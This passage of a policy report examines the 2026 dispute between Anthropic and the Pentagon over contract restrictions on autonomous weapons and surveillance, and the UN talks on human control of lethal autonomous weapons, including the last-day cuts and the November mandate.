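The House committee's shorter version told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive but left it more of the decisions. In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include robust limits. Each chamber released a version of the bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they had not yet resolved their differences. None of these provisions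 was law at that point.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how armed forces use their software. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model was already part of the Maven targeting system, refused to remove two restrictions from its contract, which barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Liang, the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that it had never used against a leading American technology company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work.

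Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

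Both sides had a reasonable case. A supplier often knows more than its customer about where a model fails, and a soldier or bystander may die if the customer ignores the supplier's warning. But voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and a commander needs to know that software will still work in the middle of a battle. The risk to the commander depends on how the supplier enforces its limits. A contract term leaves the software running, and the company can complain or sue afterwards, but a company that can switch off or alter the model remotely may leave the commander without it when it is most needed.

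The June presidential memorandum covers both. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not explicitly order this, but the reading is plausible after what happened to Anthropic.

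Federal courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic. In August a court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld, 2–1, a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

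Neither ruling established how much human control a weapon needs, because the August ruling was about why the government acted and the September ruling was about the risk it identified. Even if Anthropic wins, its restriction on autonomous weapons has much the same limit as Directive 3000.09. The restriction would stop the Pentagon from letting Claude select and attack targets by itself, but not from using Claude in Maven to point out places of interest that an officer then approves as targets.

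## What have states agreed about human control?

In September 2026, the members of a UN weapons convention agreed that the lawful use of lethal autonomous weapons requires "control and human judgment". They did not settle what a person must be able to do once the weapon is switched on, and the text is not binding. The text covers weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, such as an air defence battery in automatic mode, but not a program that only lists buildings for officers to approve.

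The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. They set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

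In 2023, members gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This meant listing what a future agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be a treaty or a political declaration.

The group met for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations argued. The final report is dated 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a meeting as if it were still on its last permitted day.

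### What changed in the text

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS shows where the negotiation stood in December 2025. The wording of the new description comes from *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, on EJIL: Talk!. Other details come from Human Rights Watch and from delegates' speeches the following week, in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

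| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Predictability and reliability | Neither word, but users should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects | Neither word, but it must be possible to understand the weapon's use and likely effects |
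| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Manufacture and transfer | States must not make or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | No such rule |
| Description of the weapon | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | A combination "operating together" that is capable of doing this "in a way that results in loss of life" |

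The table omits an important intermediate step. By July 2026, the chair's draft required that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. It also covered traceability and explainability. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called these requirements "essential to ensuring that human control is meaningful". They were removed in September. Brazil complained that references to reliability and predictability had been in "all the previous versions of the rolling text", but the December version contains neither word.

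Human Rights Watch also objects that the final report refers only to international humanitarian law, the law that governs how wars are fought, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because the chair described the agreed standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Norway had said that a similar American proposal should still cover human rights law where that applies in war.

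### An argument about word order

Delegates spent hours on a small change in wording, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another set of automatic transcripts, records their reasons. Israel feared that people would read the old phrase as a single concept that required ongoing human control of the weapon. Pakistan replied that in the new order "human" describes only the judgement, which could suggest that a machine may control itself. Norway was very sceptical of the change and said that the existing wording was already "a major concession". Greece could accept the new order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

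States found it harder to agree on human control after somebody activates the weapon. Ireland proposed requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore considered this impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. It also thought constant control contradicted the idea of autonomy.

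Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control. If the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. The law already obliges attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, so a decision made before activation may not always be enough.

For example, if eight missiles are approaching an air defence battery in automatic mode, with 5 seconds for each, the supervisor cannot reconsider every shot, as Singapore said. But the supervisor can switch the battery off if headquarters reports that an airliner has strayed into the area. Norway's version would require the supervisor to have that power and a working radio to receive the warning, but it would not require anyone to approve each shot.

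Israel, by contrast, said that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its settings and the planning of a mission, and it opposed wording that might require a human determination for every use. The ICRC said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. They can do this partly by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration. Nigeria and Norway also wanted to restore a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. Norway said a person would then have to renew the permission before the weapon could continue.

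The final phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough for governments on both sides to accept. Hours before the report was adopted, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. States have therefore agreed that a human role is necessary, but not on whether a human decision is sufficient if the weapon fires three hours later.

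### The last-day cuts

On 3 September many delegations said they could accept the chair's revised draft but warned against weakening it. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone", according to a United Nations transcript. The next day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that opposition from the US and Russia had put agreement in doubt.

The most detailed account of what followed comes from a Washington Post investigation, which *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) summarises for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Post relied on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. They described a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers in the room, in which American and Russian diplomats made extensive changes. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

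Austria's public statement supports part of this. It said that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

Some provisions are missing for a different reason. A United Nations transcript shows that the chair himself removed the rule on manufacture and transfer on 3 September. He did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded to them like treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

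IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the cuts included a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. That is hard to reconcile with the December text, which asked for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, and a person could make that assessment before activating the weapon. A rule requiring human review of every target would have gone much further and ruled out most of the weapons the group was discussing.

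In the public sessions, neither government explained in detail why it wanted these particular safeguards removed. The United States said its main concern was that the text should state existing legal principles correctly and make clear when something was not a legal principle, especially as members belong to different treaties. The following week, it said the group had needed more time on some subjects, including when states should review modified weapons. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide for itself on the forms and methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

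According to the chair, some delegations resisted "predictable" and similar words because they did not regard them as agreed legal terms or think that everyone understood them in the same way. Britain said, according to a United Nations transcript, that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use all three. In engineering, "traceable" generally means that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not that an investigator can trace a weapon to a responsible commander.

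This is a much better reason to define the words than to delete them. Britain and Australia proposed adding "sufficiently" or "adequately", which would have avoided any demand for perfect prediction. Ukraine, which was fighting a war, called predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user wants both. The Washington Post noted that the Pentagon's own directive has provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. American officials therefore seem to have objected less to the practices than to an international text that might make them obligatory.

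The consensus rule also shaped the outcome. States that badly wanted a report had more to lose if the talks collapsed than states content with existing law, so their warnings against further cuts had little influence.

### Which battle management systems fit the description?

Before the group adopted the description, the chair recorded that whether a system meets it depends on what the system "is capable of doing", not on its purpose or primary function.

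A Patriot battery in automatic mode easily fits the description. It can identify, select and attack an aircraft, and its missiles can kill the crew. It fits even though a supervisor has an abort button, because it can attack without anybody pressing anything. On the chair's reading, the battery probably still fits in semi-automatic mode, since the crew can switch it back to automatic. A ship's gun that could hit a crewed helicopter would fit even while firing at an uncrewed missile.

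A weapon still fits the description if personnel choose a category of targets in advance. The chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets" that personnel have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. American policy makes much the same distinction between any tank in a valley and three marked tanks beside a bridge.

A program that selects targets is outside the description if no attack can happen until a person approves it. The quality of the approval doesn't matter, so an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name counts as intervening just as much as one who spends 20 minutes, and the targeting cell that had no dates in its files would also be outside the description. But if engineers built the same program with a setting that skipped the approval and sent targets straight to armed drones, the program and drones together would be capable of attacking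 by themselves, even if nobody had ever used that setting.

Networks are the least certain case. A satellite may detect an object, software on a distant server may choose it as a target, and a launcher somewhere else may fire. The older phrase "functionally integrated" suggested that a component counted only if the weapon could not work without it. EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the older phrase would have excluded the station, but "operating together" might include it.

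The chair said that the new phrase had essentially the same meaning and avoided words that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this. He points out that in a network, the parts that find, check and attack a target may change from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Equipment that is not a weapon could then need a legal review because it might contribute to an autonomous attack.

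This quickly becomes difficult. A network with three sensors, two targeting programs and four launchers has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible routes from detection to firing. If one program always requires an officer's approval and the other does not, half of the routes have no human approval, and the network as a whole can attack autonomously. An assessor who examined only the first program would miss this. If every launcher could fire only on a valid human order, all 24 routes would require approval.

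A lock at the launcher would also be easier to inspect than every program in a network such as the US Army's IBCS or Golden Dome, though it would not improve the approval itself.

### The November decision

At their Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

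This result can reasonably be defended. Switzerland had said in September that merely renewing the old mandate would not match the urgency of the issue or the progress already made. The new mandate requires the group to produce an instrument, so another list of elements would not be enough. Switzerland wanted a binding agreement but was open to combining binding rules with political commitments, which the November wording allows.

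Singapore had argued on practical grounds for moving slowly. It accepted that many states would see a binding instrument as the "gold standard", but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed outside it. Such states can more easily join a process with no fixed legal outcome, although they can also use the consensus rule to keep the result weak.

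The decision falls well short of what the ICRC had asked for in August, which was a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument in 2027. The ICRC also said that any such instrument would need two rules missing even from the stronger July draft. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

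The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one when they get off, and a machine may not detect the change. An air defence battery that fired only at missiles could comply with both rules, but a drone that searched by itself for buildings in military use could not, because a building's use can change, as it did in Minab.

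Some governments consider existing law sufficient and see no need for such additions. Israel argues that the laws of war already apply in full to autonomous weapons, and that human control is one possible way of complying with them rather than a separate rule. A commander who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians would already be breaking the law. Turkey, which shares much of this view, said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

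The argument is right that autonomy creates no exemption from the law, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave the details unsettled, because states read the same law differently. Norway and Israel both appealed to existing rules but reached different conclusions about whether people must be able to reconsider after a weapon is activated. Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. A new agreement could at least settle which reading applies to the states that join it.

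Campaigners' counts of support for a treaty differ because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, had recorded 130 states that generally supported a binding instrument. By 4 September, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the group's text, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. These states were referring to drafts from before the last-day cuts, though Brazil, Mexico and others still wanted negotiations afterwards. Campaigners at the November conference counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. None of these majorities can force a decision under the consensus rule.

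Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they agreed a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. The UN General Assembly can also act by majority vote, and in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) it affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons as well as the laws of war. But Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, and the major military powers could stay out of a separate treaty. Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive. South Africa wants negotiations but fears that rival processes would deepen divisions.

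### Talks that could cover targeting software

Separate UN discussions cover military AI more broadly. They began in December 2024, when the General Assembly passed a resolution asking for states' views, with a specific focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Further discussions took place in June 2026. Programs such as Maven, Gospel and Lavender fall within the scope of these discussions even if a person approves every target.

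In a broad forum, participants can discuss a program's risks without first proving that it is part of a weapon. But "military AI" also includes software for repairs, supplies and medical care, which hardly needs the same rules as software that lists people to attack.

States could limit the discussion to software that proposes specific targets or estimates civilian harm. They could then agree to keep records of what a program recommended, when somebody last verified the information and how long a person spent checking it. They could do this without settling the dispute about autonomy. But armed forces would probably resist publishing the records, and other states would have little way of knowing whether anyone kept them unless governments gave outside investigators access.
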